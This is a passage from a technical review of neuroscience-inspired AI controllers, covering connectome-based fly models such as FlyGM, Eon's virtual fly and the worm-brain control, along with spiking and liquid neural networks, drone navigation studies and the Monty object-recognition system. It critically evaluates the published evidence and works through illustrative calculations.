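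The perceptron's input layer has 32 units, like FlyGM's encoder. That makes it a reasonable control, but an engineer trying to build the best conventional controller would be unlikely to choose it. The results table leaves out the expert, which is such a controller. FlyGM also needs more memory and more computation per step than a perceptron, so learning in fewer updates doesn't mean it learns with less memory or computation. Five standard types of graph network did even worse, but the team gave each neuron 4 to 16 numbers instead of 32 to fit these networks on one processor.

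All the graphs learned from the same conventional expert, so this training doesn't obviously favour one over another. But it does limit what FlyGM's walking shows about the wiring. The expert had already learned to reproduce the alternating tripod gait of real flies, in which three legs step while three stand, so FlyGM could have learned it entirely from the demonstrations.

### The sign of glutamate

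FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, as it mostly is in mammals. In flies, glutamate excites muscles, but the review *The Neurotransmitters Involved in Drosophila Alcohol-Induced Behaviors* finds no conclusive evidence that it is excitatory in the brain. The review describes how glutamate inhibits cells in the smell and vision systems by opening a chloride channel.

Shiu and colleagues estimated that about 24% of fly neurons release glutamate and treated them as inhibitory, so if this is an error, it affects a lot of the network. Some glutamate connections may well be excitatory, and nobody can yet identify which ones across a whole brain. But when the team made all of them excitatory as a check, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false positive rate in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%. For its signed weights, FlyGM cites *The fly connectome reveals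 a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024), which also makes glutamate connections negative.

So FlyGM probably has the wrong sign for most of a quarter of its neurons, yet its signed weights still beat unit weights on the hardest turn. Perhaps the synapse counts matter more than the signs, or the trained parts compensate. The benefit may also have little to do with biological accuracy. An easy test would be to retrain FlyGM with glutamate made inhibitory. If performance didn't improve, that would weaken the argument that FlyGM works because it copies the fly faithfully.

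### Other tests of the exact wiring

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how easily a connectome can get credit for an advantage that comes from its starting weights. The experiment compared a fly-vision network of about 1.5 million connections with a random graph. When both started from weights trained on the connectome, the connectome had an error of 0.514 after five training steps, against 0.698 for the random graph. The difference shrank to 0.002, in favour of the random graph, when both started from the same untrained weights.

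This is a useful warning about starting weights, but weak evidence that wiring doesn't matter. Dhiman stopped training after five or ten steps, when no network had learned much. The stricter, degree-preserving control also left most of the wiring in place, because it made only 250,000 swaps of two connections each, enough to move about a third of the graph.

The strongest evidence for the wiring comes from an untrained model, because it has no trained parts that could compensate for damaged wiring or account for the model's success. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) had simulated flies navigate to sources placed in an arena. Flies with the measured wiring reached 95% of the sources. Flies with rewired brains, in which each neuron kept its signs and its number of connections, reached 18%. No rewired fly did as well as the worst intact one.

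Rewiring also made the network much less active, which makes the comparison less fair. Motor neurons for the front legs fired at less than a quarter of their normal rate, and an important group of output neurons produced 7.5 spikes per step instead of 154. A fairer comparison would raise the rewired network's overall excitability to compensate, though it might still perform much worse than the original.

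A robot with a different body may need much less of the map. In *FlyCNS*, Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026) gave each leg of a simulated four-legged robot its own controller and penalized messages between the legs and a central coordinator. They used the fly's connectome only for a rough measure of how varied the pathways are in each direction, which suggested using 55% of the traffic for messages going up to the coordinator and 45% for messages coming down. A small term in the training loss encouraged this split. With about 22% of full traffic, the robot scored 0.88 for following commands, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 at full traffic. A learned router without the fly's statistic scored 0.44 or 0.77, depending on the commands. Since 55 to 45 is nearly even, a comparison with a 50–50 split would best show how much the fly's statistic contributes.

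### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean off dust and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, indicated on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the simulation works. The brain is the integrate-and-fire model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The program activates sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model when a leg touches sugar, and touch neurons from the antennae when virtual dust builds up. After the brain model has run for that interval, the program reads a few output neurons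 and turns their activity into commands for the body.

Most of these are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and another type starts grooming. Feeding depends on MN9. None of them moves a leg directly, so Eon uses separate walking controllers, slightly modified from existing ones, that had already learned by imitation to move six legs like a fly.

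Eon Systems compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable as engineering, but the company also notes that a real fly's descending neurons work in networks, in which some recruit others. A fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons, and Eon uses only a handful.

In its explanation, the company claims much less than the word "upload" implies. It says the team chose some links between brain and body by hand, and that an exchange every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. It calls the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, though an uploaded fly should at least behave differently when it's hungry. Eon also warns against treating the demonstration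 as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

Outside researchers objected mainly to what viewers would infer from the video. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with ready-made gaits can make even noise look like behaviour. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model and the flybody simulation, says he thinks any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

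The criticism is convincing for the walking but less so for the feeding, because the path from sugar neurons to MN9 runs through the mapped brain, and shuffling the weights almost always broke that path in the earlier tests. Eon could test how much of the video depends on the brain by replacing the brain with a short script: groom if dusty, eat if touching sugar, otherwise walk towards the food. If viewers couldn't tell the difference, the demonstration would mainly be evidence for the body model.

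### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd control called a "digital sphinx". They gave the simulated fly the brain of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 neurons, which is fewer than the number of motor neurons a fly uses for its legs alone.

The fly's body has 148 sensor readings of leg and body angles and how fast they change. The team mixed these at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, including those that would normally detect chemicals. They left the worm's synapses unchanged and trained only a decoder, an artificial network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on 42 leg actuators. Reinforcement learning rewarded the decoder for matching the movements of real flies. The fly body then walked very realistically,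 with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs.

The worm's wiring acted as a pool of varied signals, which the decoder learned to combine into a gait. The wiring can't have contained instructions for six-legged walking. Brunton's team thinks a randomly connected network would do just as well. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved, similarly told The Transmitter that about 300 neurons contain enough randomness to map onto fly legs.

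A small calculation shows why this matters for anyone who judges a model by how lifelike it looks. Suppose that this kind of training produces good walking in 95 of 100 attempts with the correct brain and in 90 of 100 with a wrong one. Seeing the fly walk then multiplies the odds that the brain is correct by

95 / 90 ≈ 1.06

which is almost no evidence at all. The percentages are invented, but any method that nearly always succeeds will give a ratio close to 1. To learn something about the wiring, an experimenter needs a test that wrong brains usually fail, like the untrained navigation task.

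Looking at activity inside the network can also mislead. The worm neurons showed a regular rhythm during walking because the moving legs sent rhythmic signals back to them. Someone expecting to find a walking circuit could easily have mistaken this for one. The same caution applies to FlyGM, whose sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity. Jin and colleagues found no such patterns in the random graph and credit the connectome. But the random graph was the weakest of their comparison networks, and its activity may have been uniform for reasons unrelated to the details of fly wiring. The rewired graph would have been a better comparison.

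The sphinx is compatible with FlyGM's claim about learning. Brunton's team showed that the wrong brain can learn to walk well, while Jin and colleagues claim that the right wiring learns in fewer updates and steers more accurately. FlyGM's results also fit the Brunton team's finding, because the scrambled brain walked straight at 3 centimetres per second with an error of only 7.77 degrees. Training the fly, worm and scrambled brains with identical encoders and decoders would make the two experiments easier to compare. The brains would also need the same number of neurons, since a fly's brain gives the decoder far more signals to use than a worm's does.

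### What the map leaves out

Pospisil and colleagues show mathematically that the number of synapses between two neurons is proportional to the strength of their effect on each other only under narrow conditions. This effect also depends on each cell's voltage, its membrane and how its synapses conduct, so it can change from moment to moment in the same brain. They propose using the map as a starting estimate and measuring the effects directly, by stimulating neurons with light and recording how others respond. The map is most reliable where it shows no connection. Only about 0.01% of possible pairs of neurons form a synapse, and most of the others probably don't affect each other directly.

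In living flies, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the fly extend its feeding tube, but the model of Shiu and colleagues doesn't reproduce this response. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which in turn inhibits a neuron that promotes feeding. In a fly, silencing Scapula could therefore allow the feeding neuron to fire. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing. A builder who starts all the units at zero will lose every circuit that works by lifting inhibition in this way.

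The other error involves Usnea, a cell type that flies need for feeding but that is unimportant in the model. Blocking neuropeptide processing in Usnea impaired feeding in the same way as silencing the cells. Neuropeptides are signalling molecules that can spread beyond a synapse, so the wiring diagram doesn't show where they act.

The fly maps also lack electrical synapses, which let current flow directly between cells. The neuroscientist Eve Marder warned in The Transmitter that models may therefore miss many parallel pathways. A connectome maps one animal at one moment, so it doesn't record how connections change with experience. The map also depends on how researchers process the images. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that reconstructions of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading can differ about as much as individual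 flies do, and that these differences break trained models of the circuit.

FlyGM deals with many of these gaps by training a descriptor for every neuron. This is sensible for building a controller, but it makes the connectome harder to test, because a descriptor can make up for a wrong sign or a missing pathway as well as for an unknown cell property.

### Work hidden in the interface

The same problem is larger in the connections between brain and body. In FlyGM, every afferent neuron receives the same 32 compressed numbers through the same gate, so a neuron that detects smells in a real fly gets joint angles and camera images. The brain map doesn't include the nerve cord, where roughly 15,000 neurons turn commands into leg movements, so the trained decoder does that job. Eon replaced the nerve cord with ready-made controllers, and the sphinx's decoder did nearly everything.

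These substitutions are easy to overlook because the diagram and the video show the brain. Builders can expose them by removing the brain, connecting the encoder directly to the decoder and retraining. If the fly walks almost as well, the connectome contributed little to the walking. Builders can also make the interface less powerful, for example by fixing the links from sensors to neurons according to what those neurons do in real flies, or by limiting the decoder to a single layer. Performance would probably drop, but more of the remaining performance would depend on the wiring.

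A map that includes the nerve cord narrows the gap further but doesn't close it. The network now reaches the motor neurons that drive the legs, but researchers have only partly worked out which muscles and sense organs many of the mapped neurons connect to, and how much force a burst of spikes produces. Someone still has to choose these connections and values or train a network to supply them.

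## Using spiking and continuous-time neurons

A builder who copies a wiring diagram still has to choose how each neuron responds over time. Real neurons retain past input for a while, unlike the units in a plain layered network. Some builders copy this with spiking neurons, and others with "liquid" neurons, which output continuous values and respond faster or slower depending on their input.

An agent doesn't need spiking or continuous-time neurons to have a memory, because a conventional recurrent network also carries its state from one step to the next. The usual choice is the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose trained gates control what it stores and discards. The question is whether spiking or continuous-time neurons can do anything that an LSTM can't.

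### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, write the neuron's voltage U as

τ dU/dt = −(U − U_rest) + RI

where I is the incoming current and R the cell's resistance. The product RI is the drive, the height above rest at which the voltage would settle if the neuron never fired. The time constant τ sets how quickly it gets there. After each spike the voltage drops back to rest.

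Take a time constant of 20 ms, a threshold 15 mV above rest and a steady drive of 20 mV. Starting from rest, the voltage climbs as

U − U_rest = 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

and reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, so t = 20 × ln 4 ≈ 27.7 ms. The neuron therefore fires about 36 times a second. With a drive of 40 mV it would fire every 9.4 ms, nearly three times as often, and with a drive of 14 mV it would never fire at all.

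The leak also makes the neuron sensitive to timing, so a single neuron can detect when two inputs arrive together. Suppose each of two incoming spikes raises the voltage by 8 mV. If they arrive together, the voltage reaches 16 mV and the neuron fires. If they arrive 20 ms apart, the first contribution has decayed to 2.9 mV when the second arrives, and the total of 10.9 mV is too low for the neuron to fire.

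A computer updates the voltage in small steps:

U[n+1] = βU[n] + I[n] − S[n]

Here the voltage is scaled so that rest is 0 and the threshold is 1. S is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise, and β is the fraction of the voltage that remains after each step, about 0.95 for steps of 1 ms. As Neftci and colleagues point out, this makes a spiking network a special case of a recurrent network, so its builders can start from existing methods for training recurrent networks.

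### Training through a step function

Those methods have difficulty with spikes because the output S is a step function of the voltage, 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. Suppose a neuron's voltage peaks at 14 mV and its threshold is 15 mV. Raising one of its input weights slightly brings the peak to 14.1 mV, but the neuron still doesn't spike, so the loss doesn't change. The gradient for that weight is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the weight where it is. The derivative is undefined exactly at the threshold. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along each path through the network, so the zeros also block learning in every earlier layer.

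A surrogate gradient gets around this by using two different functions. The network still produces real spikes when it runs, but during backpropagation the program replaces the derivative of the step with that of a smooth curve. One common choice is

1 / (k|U − 1| + 1)²

with k setting the steepness. If k is 10, the neuron that peaked at 14 mV (0.93 in scaled units) gets a derivative of 0.36. One that only reached half the threshold gets 0.03. The neurons closest to firing, or closest to not firing, change the most.

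This works well in practice, but the result isn't the true gradient. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, built a tiny network in which the two point in opposite directions. They used steep but smooth units, so that a true gradient existed for comparison. One weight affects the output through two paths, one positive and one negative. The unit on the negative path is almost fully on, so it barely responds to small changes. Leaving out a common positive factor, the true gradient from their settings is

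0.0035 − 0.0007 = +0.0028

The surrogate comes from a flatter curve, which treats the nearly saturated unit as if it could still respond:

0.0114 − 0.0173 = −0.0059

Gradient descent would then move this weight the wrong way.

Neftci and colleagues had suggested thinking of the surrogate as the gradient of a hidden, smoother loss. Gygax and Zenke tested this by adding up the surrogate's slopes around a closed loop in the space of weights. For the gradient of any loss, the sum would be zero. It wasn't, so no such loss exists. Making the surrogate steeper brings it closer to the real step but makes training unstable. For neurons that fire at random, with a probability that rises with voltage, the surrogate does have a sound theoretical basis if its shape matches the way the probability rises.

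Surrogates also help with neurons that never fire. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) explains that surrogates let errors travel back through a silent neuron. The weights on its incoming connections can then change if spikes arrive through them, and these changes may bring the neuron to its threshold. The weights on its outgoing connections don't change until it fires, because it has sent nothing through them.

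Memory is often the more immediate problem. The standard method, backpropagation through time, treats each time step as another layer and must store the whole history. For 1,000 neurons and one second of activity in 1 ms steps, that means a million voltages for every training example, plus the synaptic currents. A forward method that updates its gradients at each step doesn't store the past, but its full form needs memory proportional to the cube of the number of neurons, here a billion values. (A later section on learning during operation covers local approximations that need less memory.) Training is also slow, because the computer must finish step 499 before it can calculate the voltage at step 500.

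### Converting a trained network into spikes

Builders can avoid surrogate gradients by training a conventional network and then converting it to a spiking one. They rescale the trained weights and replace each unit with a spiking neuron whose firing rate represents the unit's output. Training then takes no more computation than it does for any conventional network.

The drawback comes later, when the network runs, because measuring a rate takes time. Suppose a unit's output was 0.37 and the spiking neuron that replaces it can fire at most once per step. After 10 steps it has fired three or four times, which could mean anything from 0.3 to 0.4. Getting the second digit takes about 100 steps, or 100 ms at 1 ms per step. In that time, the shoebox-sized robot's central policy could choose new leg movements five times.

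Neftci and colleagues note that averaging over many neurons shortens the wait but requires more neurons. High firing rates also shorten it, but the neurons then lose much of the silence that made spikes attractive. A converted network also doesn't use the precise timing of its spikes, so it can't do the coincidence detection described above without further training. Conversion makes sense for recognising a still image when a good conventional network already exists. For a controller that has to react quickly, training with surrogates is more promising because the network can learn to use a single well-timed spike.

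None of this shows that spikes improve behaviour. Neftci and colleagues cite the encouraging result that recurrent spiking networks with slow internal dynamics performed about as well as LSTMs. FlyGM's spiking baseline did far worse, but it was a poor test. The main practical argument for spikes is that they use less energy on suitable chips.

### How a liquid neuron changes speed

Many neurons in small animals don't spike. They pass on graded voltages, and this is where the liquid time-constant neuron comes from. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, start with a state x that leaks away at a fixed rate while its synapses push on it:

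dx/dt = −x/τ + S

In a real neuron, the push from a synapse depends on the cell's own voltage. Open channels pull the voltage towards a particular value, and the pull weakens as the voltage gets closer. If f measures how far the channels are open and A is the value they pull towards, then

S = f × (A − x)

Substituting this into the first equation and collecting the terms in x gives

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

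The factor in front of x determines how fast the state moves. In an ordinary leaky neuron it is 1/τ. Here it is 1/τ + f, so the effective time constant is

1 / (1/τ + f) = τ / (1 + τf)

A small trained network computes f from the current input and the neurons' states, so the input controls the speed. The table shows the effect for a neuron with τ = 100 ms and A = 1, if f stays constant.

| Input | f, per second | Effective time constant | Value at which x settles |
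|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 83 ms | 0.17 |
| Medium | 10 | 50 ms | 0.50 |
| Strong | 40 | 20 ms | 0.80 |

With strong input the neuron covers 63% of the distance to its final value in 20 ms, about four times as fast as with weak input. A drone could use this to smooth out flicker in a dull scene and still react quickly when its target moves. But when f can't be negative, input can only shorten the time constant below τ, so a neuron that needs a long memory must have a large τ. Hasani and colleagues also prove that x stays between 0 and A, or within the corresponding range for several inputs, so even a huge input can't make it grow without limit.

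The word "liquid" has caused some confusion. MIT News' *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* contrasts liquid networks, whose parameters it describes as changing over time, with networks that learn only during training. But in the equation, τ, A and the weights inside f stay fixed after training. The effective time constant changes with the input and goes back when the input does, which is useful but isn't learning.

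### Replacing the solver with a formula

Because f keeps changing, a computer has to follow the liquid equation in small steps. Hasani and colleagues designed a stable update for this:

x_new = (x + Δt × fA) / (1 + Δt × (1/τ + f))

For the strong input in the table and a starting value of 0, one 10 ms step gives 0.267 and ten 1 ms steps give 0.309, while the exact answer is 0.315. Smaller steps are more accurate but require more computation, and backpropagation also has to store every step.

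The closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC, removes the steps. Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, give its formula as

x(t) = σ(−ft) × g + [1 − σ(−ft)] × h

where σ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1 and f, g and h are the outputs of three trained networks that share their first layers. The state is a mixture of g and h, and the elapsed time t shifts the mixture towards h. If f is 40 per second, then after 10 ms the state is 40% g and 60% h. After 100 ms only 2% of g is left. One pass through the network gives the answer for any gap between readings.

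The derivation assumes that the input stays constant between readings. *MTLiquid* (2026), a paper on health monitors, reports that the formula is roughly ten times as fast as solving the equation. According to *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026), it takes about as much computation as an LSTM. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) points out that the approximation becomes less accurate when the nonlinear part of the equation is large compared with the decay.

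That matters less than it might seem, because builders train the closed-form network directly instead of converting a trained liquid one. But it does mean the network keeps little of the original neuron. At t = 0 the formula gives an even mixture of g and h, whereas a real leaky neuron would still be at its previous value. The CfC is perhaps best understood as a gated recurrent network that takes elapsed time as an extra input.

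### Nineteen neurons steering a car

The best-known liquid networks also borrow from the worm *C. elegans*. In 2019, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built controllers for mobile robots and robot arms from small patterns of connection in the worm's nervous system, using a search algorithm to set the parameters (*Designing worm-inspired neural networks for interpretable robotic control*).

A year later, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) introduced the "neural circuit policy" in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* and used it to steer a real car. Its neurons form four layers: sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. Most possible connections are missing, and some neurons feed back into their own layer. The design follows the general plan of the worm's nervous system but, unlike the worm brain in the digital sphinx, doesn't reproduce individual synapses.

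The controller's 19 neurons, which made headlines, receive their input from a conventional convolutional network that reduces each camera image to 32 features. The neurons turn these features into a steering command through 253 synapses. The whole system has about 75,000 parameters, nearly all of them in the convolutional part, but Yuan (2020) reports that it was still 63 times smaller than the purely convolutional network it was compared with.

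In the passive test, the team compared each network's steering with a human driver's on recordings from public roads. In the active test, the networks steered a car around a private track while the team added increasing amounts of noise to the camera images. The LSTM did best in the passive test but drove badly once there was noise. This matters for anyone who evaluates controllers on recordings, because a recording can't show how a small steering error moves the car and changes the images that follow.

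The private track was narrower than a public road and had no lane markings. None of the networks trained on public roads, including the worm-inspired one, could drive well there, so the team retrained them all on recordings of a human driving the track. The study's evidence for better generalisation therefore covers noise on a familiar track, but not a new kind of road.

The network had so few neurons that the team could plot each one's activity and changing time constant along the route. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says they could identify each cell's role in any driving decision, and that the network focused on the kerbside and the horizon. The claim about cell roles concerns the 19 neurons, but the one about focus is mostly about the convolutional front end. An inspector could trace a sharp left turn back through the controller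 to one of the 32 features and still not know why a shadow had triggered that feature.

### The drone study

In 2023, Chahine and colleagues gave the networks a harder task. A human pilot flew a drone towards objects in a wood, and the networks learned to imitate the pilot from camera images alone. Each network then had to fly the drone to a red camping chair about 10 metres away. A flight succeeded if the drone stopped within 2 metres of the chair and kept it centred for 10 seconds.

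The team compared six networks in four places: the training wood, another part of the same wood, a campus lawn with buildings around it, and a brick patio with other chairs as distractions. Each network made 40 flights in each place.

| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form liquid (CfC) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Neural circuit policy | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
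| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolution | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE are recurrent networks whose states also follow differential equations, but without the liquid form. Their poor results suggest that continuous time alone doesn't explain the liquid networks' advantage.

The CfC's advantage in unfamiliar places is large. On the lawn it succeeded in 36 of 40 flights and the LSTM in 25, and on the patio the CfC succeeded in 27 and the LSTM in 11. In the woods, though, the two were only one flight apart. The paper says that both liquid networks outperformed the others, but on the lawn the LSTM beat the neural circuit policy by 25 flights to 23.

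From 20 metres, twice the distance in training, the CfC reached the chair in nine flights out of ten, the neural circuit policy in five and the LSTM in none. From 30 metres, the CfC reached it in two. (The same table gives the temporal convolution a 5% success rate at 10 metres, which is impossible with ten flights, so the table contains at least one mistake.) When the chair moved, the CfC followed it past 8.8 checkpoints on average and the LSTM past 5.8.

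Chahine and colleagues credit the liquid neurons, which they say capture the causal structure of the task. The comparison doesn't establish this, because both liquid networks also had the sparse four-layer wiring. Testing an LSTM with the same wiring and a fully connected CfC would show whether the neurons or the wiring matters. Training each network several times would also help, since 40 flights show how reliable one trained network is but not how much results vary between training runs. Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, who wasn't involved, called the performance remarkable in MIT News but said other experiments needed to confirm it.

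Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, partly confirmed this in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*. They trained networks in simulation to fly from one coloured marker to the next, turning left at red markers and right at blue ones. The liquid networks had 34 neurons, and the LSTM had about 25 times as many parameters as they did. In a simple simulator with up to 100 markers in a row, a CfC trained on three images a second passed 83.4 markers on average, while the LSTM passed 1.4 at the same image rate. The LSTM usually reached one marker but went wrong when it had to continue to the next.

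In a more realistic simulator with two markers, the gap was much smaller. The CfC got past the first marker in 79% of runs and the LSTM in 72%.

The experiment also included a CfC trained on nine images a second but flown at three. It passed an average of only 2.3 markers in the simple simulator. The formula accepts any time gap, but this network had trained on only one value of t and apparently couldn't handle another. Training on irregular gaps raised the average to 56.1, and that version was the best in the realistic simulator, with 96% at the first marker. So a builder who wants a network to handle irregular timing has to train it on irregular timing, even if it uses liquid neurons.

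### Liquid AI's models without liquid neurons

Several of the researchers behind liquid networks founded Liquid AI, which makes language models small enough for phones and laptops. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains how the company chose the design of its LFM2 models, which range from 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. An automated search combined many kinds of building block, including CfCs and another liquid design called Liquid-S4. The company scored the candidate designs on more than 50 evaluations and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor.

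The search repeatedly selected designs without liquid neurons. Most layers in LFM2 are gated short convolutions, and the rest use attention. The version with 1.2 billion parameters has 10 convolution layers and 6 attention layers. A convolution layer multiplies its signal by a gate that depends on the input, mixes each token (a word or piece of a word) with the two before it, and multiplies the result by another gate. It has no differential equation or time constant. When the designers added more elaborate sequence blocks, overall quality didn't improve and the models usually became slower or needed more memory.

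The review *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) still lists LFM2 as "liquid-inspired", which is a generous description. LFM2 keeps gates that depend on the input, but LSTMs had those long before liquid networks existed.

The inventors' own company had a strong incentive to prefer liquid neurons, so the result is strong evidence against using them in language models. It is much weaker evidence against using them in drones, because tokens arrive in order with no meaningful gap between them, which leaves a neuron that tracks elapsed time with nothing to measure. Research on liquid gates also continues. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) adds to an attention model a gate that accumulates the effect of the input over the time between readings.

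### When an LSTM is enough

Results were mixed even in the original tests. Hasani and colleagues compared their liquid network with an LSTM and three continuous-time networks on seven tasks, and it had the best average on four. Its only large win was in traffic forecasting, where its squared error was 0.099, against 0.169 for the LSTM. In detecting whether a room was occupied, it beat the runner-up by less than 0.1 percentage points. It came last at recognising human activities from one set of sensor data, and the LSTM was better at reading handwritten digits one piece at a time. Predicting the motion of a simulated running robot is closer to what an agent needs, and on that task the liquid network had about 8% less error than the LSTM.

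Its inventors also warn that it isn't the obvious choice for tasks with long delays between cause and effect. Like many continuous-time networks, it has vanishing gradients, meaning the training signal shrinks as it travels back through time until early events barely affect the weights. The LSTM's gates were designed largely to prevent this.

Uneven timing is the best reason to try a liquid neuron. When a camera drops frames, or a sensor reports only when something changes, the gaps between readings carry information. Even on such data, the LSTM deserves a fairer test than it usually gets. A builder can give it the time since the last reading as an extra input, although Quach and colleagues say that an LSTM can't handle irregular data. On another activity dataset, Hasani and colleagues report 79.7% for a plain recurrent network with this extra input and 88.2% for the liquid network, but they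 took the first score from an earlier paper and didn't rerun that network under the same conditions. The drone work most needs a comparison with an LSTM that receives elapsed time and is trained on the same irregular flights.

The drone results are also a reason to try a CfC when an agent has a small computer and will work in places that look unlike its training data. A CfC needs about as much computation to run as an LSTM, so a team can train both and fly them on the same day. The shoebox-sized robot has less reason to use one, because its foot sensors report at a steady rate and a caught foot already produces a clear signal. It would be sensible to start with a small LSTM, or no memory at all.

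## Dividing the agent into modules and levels

After choosing the neurons, a builder must decide how to group them. Many conventional robot policies are one large network from camera to motor, and training determines what each part does. Brains are more divided. The cortex repeats similar circuits across its surface, slow regions guide faster ones, and the hippocampus and its neighbours hold maps that help an animal plan. Researchers have built a system based on each of these ideas, but the evidence that the division helps is much stronger for some than for others.

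### Monty and the cortical column

Neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to share inputs and connect heavily with one another. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that these local groups, called cortical columns, are copies of one basic unit. Jeff Hawkins and colleagues developed this into the Thousand Brains Theory, in which every column learns models of whole objects by tracking how its own small patch of skin or retina moves. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tests Monty, the first program built on the theory. The researchers work at the Thousand Brains Project, which publishes Monty's code.

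Monty consists of sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system. A sensor module views a tiny patch of surface through a camera that also measures depth. It reduces the 64-by-64-pixel image to a short message about the point at the centre. The message gives the point's position, which way the surface faces and curves there, and a few features such as colour. All of Monty's parts exchange messages in this format, with positions given relative to the body.

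A learning module plays the role of the column. For each object it keeps a reference frame, which is a separate set of 3D coordinates, and it stores what the sensor found at each location in that frame. During training the researchers gave Monty the name and the rotation of every object. It saw each one from 14 angles, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. Learning consists of storing new points, with no backpropagation. (The team compares this to Hebbian learning, which the next section explains.)

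To recognise an object, the module maintains a long list of hypotheses. Each one combines an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. The first observation supplies the rotations. If the sensor sees a surface facing up, and the mug model contains a similar point facing left, then the mug could be lying at the angle between the two:

object's rotation = observed orientation × (stored orientation)⁻¹

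Monty can therefore recognise a rotation it never saw in training, without trying out a fixed list of angles. When the sensor moves by v, each hypothesis updates its location using the rotation R that it assumes:

new location = old location + R⁻¹v

The module then compares the new observation with the points stored near that location. The evidence goes up if the surface orientation matches and down if it doesn't. A matching colour can add evidence, but a wrong colour never subtracts any, so the module can still recognise a blue banana as a banana.

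### Telling a mug from a can

Suppose Monty has to distinguish a red mug from a red soup can. Both have a radius of 4 cm, and the mug's handle sticks out by 3 cm. Let a matching orientation score 1 point, a mismatch −1, and a matching colour an extra half point. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by 2 points. (These numbers are invented, and the real program would track many locations and rotations for each object.)

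| Observation | Evidence for the mug | Evidence for the can |
|---|---|---|
| Curved red wall | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Curved red wall, 3 cm higher up | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Thin red surface, 3 cm out from the wall | 4.5 | 2.0 |

A sensor that wandered at random could stay on the wall for a long time without learning anything. Monty's hypothesis-testing policy chooses the third observation deliberately. It lays the mug model over the can model, lined up at the sensor's current location, and looks for the mug point x that is farthest from anything on the can:

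target = the x with the largest distance to its nearest can point

This distance is zero for points on the outer wall and 3 cm for the outer edge of the handle, so the sensor goes to the handle's edge. The same policy can distinguish two rotations of one mug because the handle is in a different place in each.

This is a clever way to choose a movement, but it added little in the tests. Leadholm and colleagues had already given Monty a finger-like sensor that follows rims, handles and other strongly curved features. Adding the hypothesis-testing policy raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. They expect the policy to help more when objects are harder to tell apart.

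Several learning modules can also work together by voting. If one finger is on the mug's rim and another is some distance away, the first finger's module uses the displacement between them to calculate where the second finger should be on the object under each of its hypotheses, and sends those locations as votes. A mug hypothesis might put the second finger on the handle. If the second module also has a hypothesis about that part of the handle, the evidence for that hypothesis increases. A hypothesis that the object is a can would put the second finger in mid-air and get no support. The modules' hypotheses therefore have to match on the object's position and rotation as well as its name.

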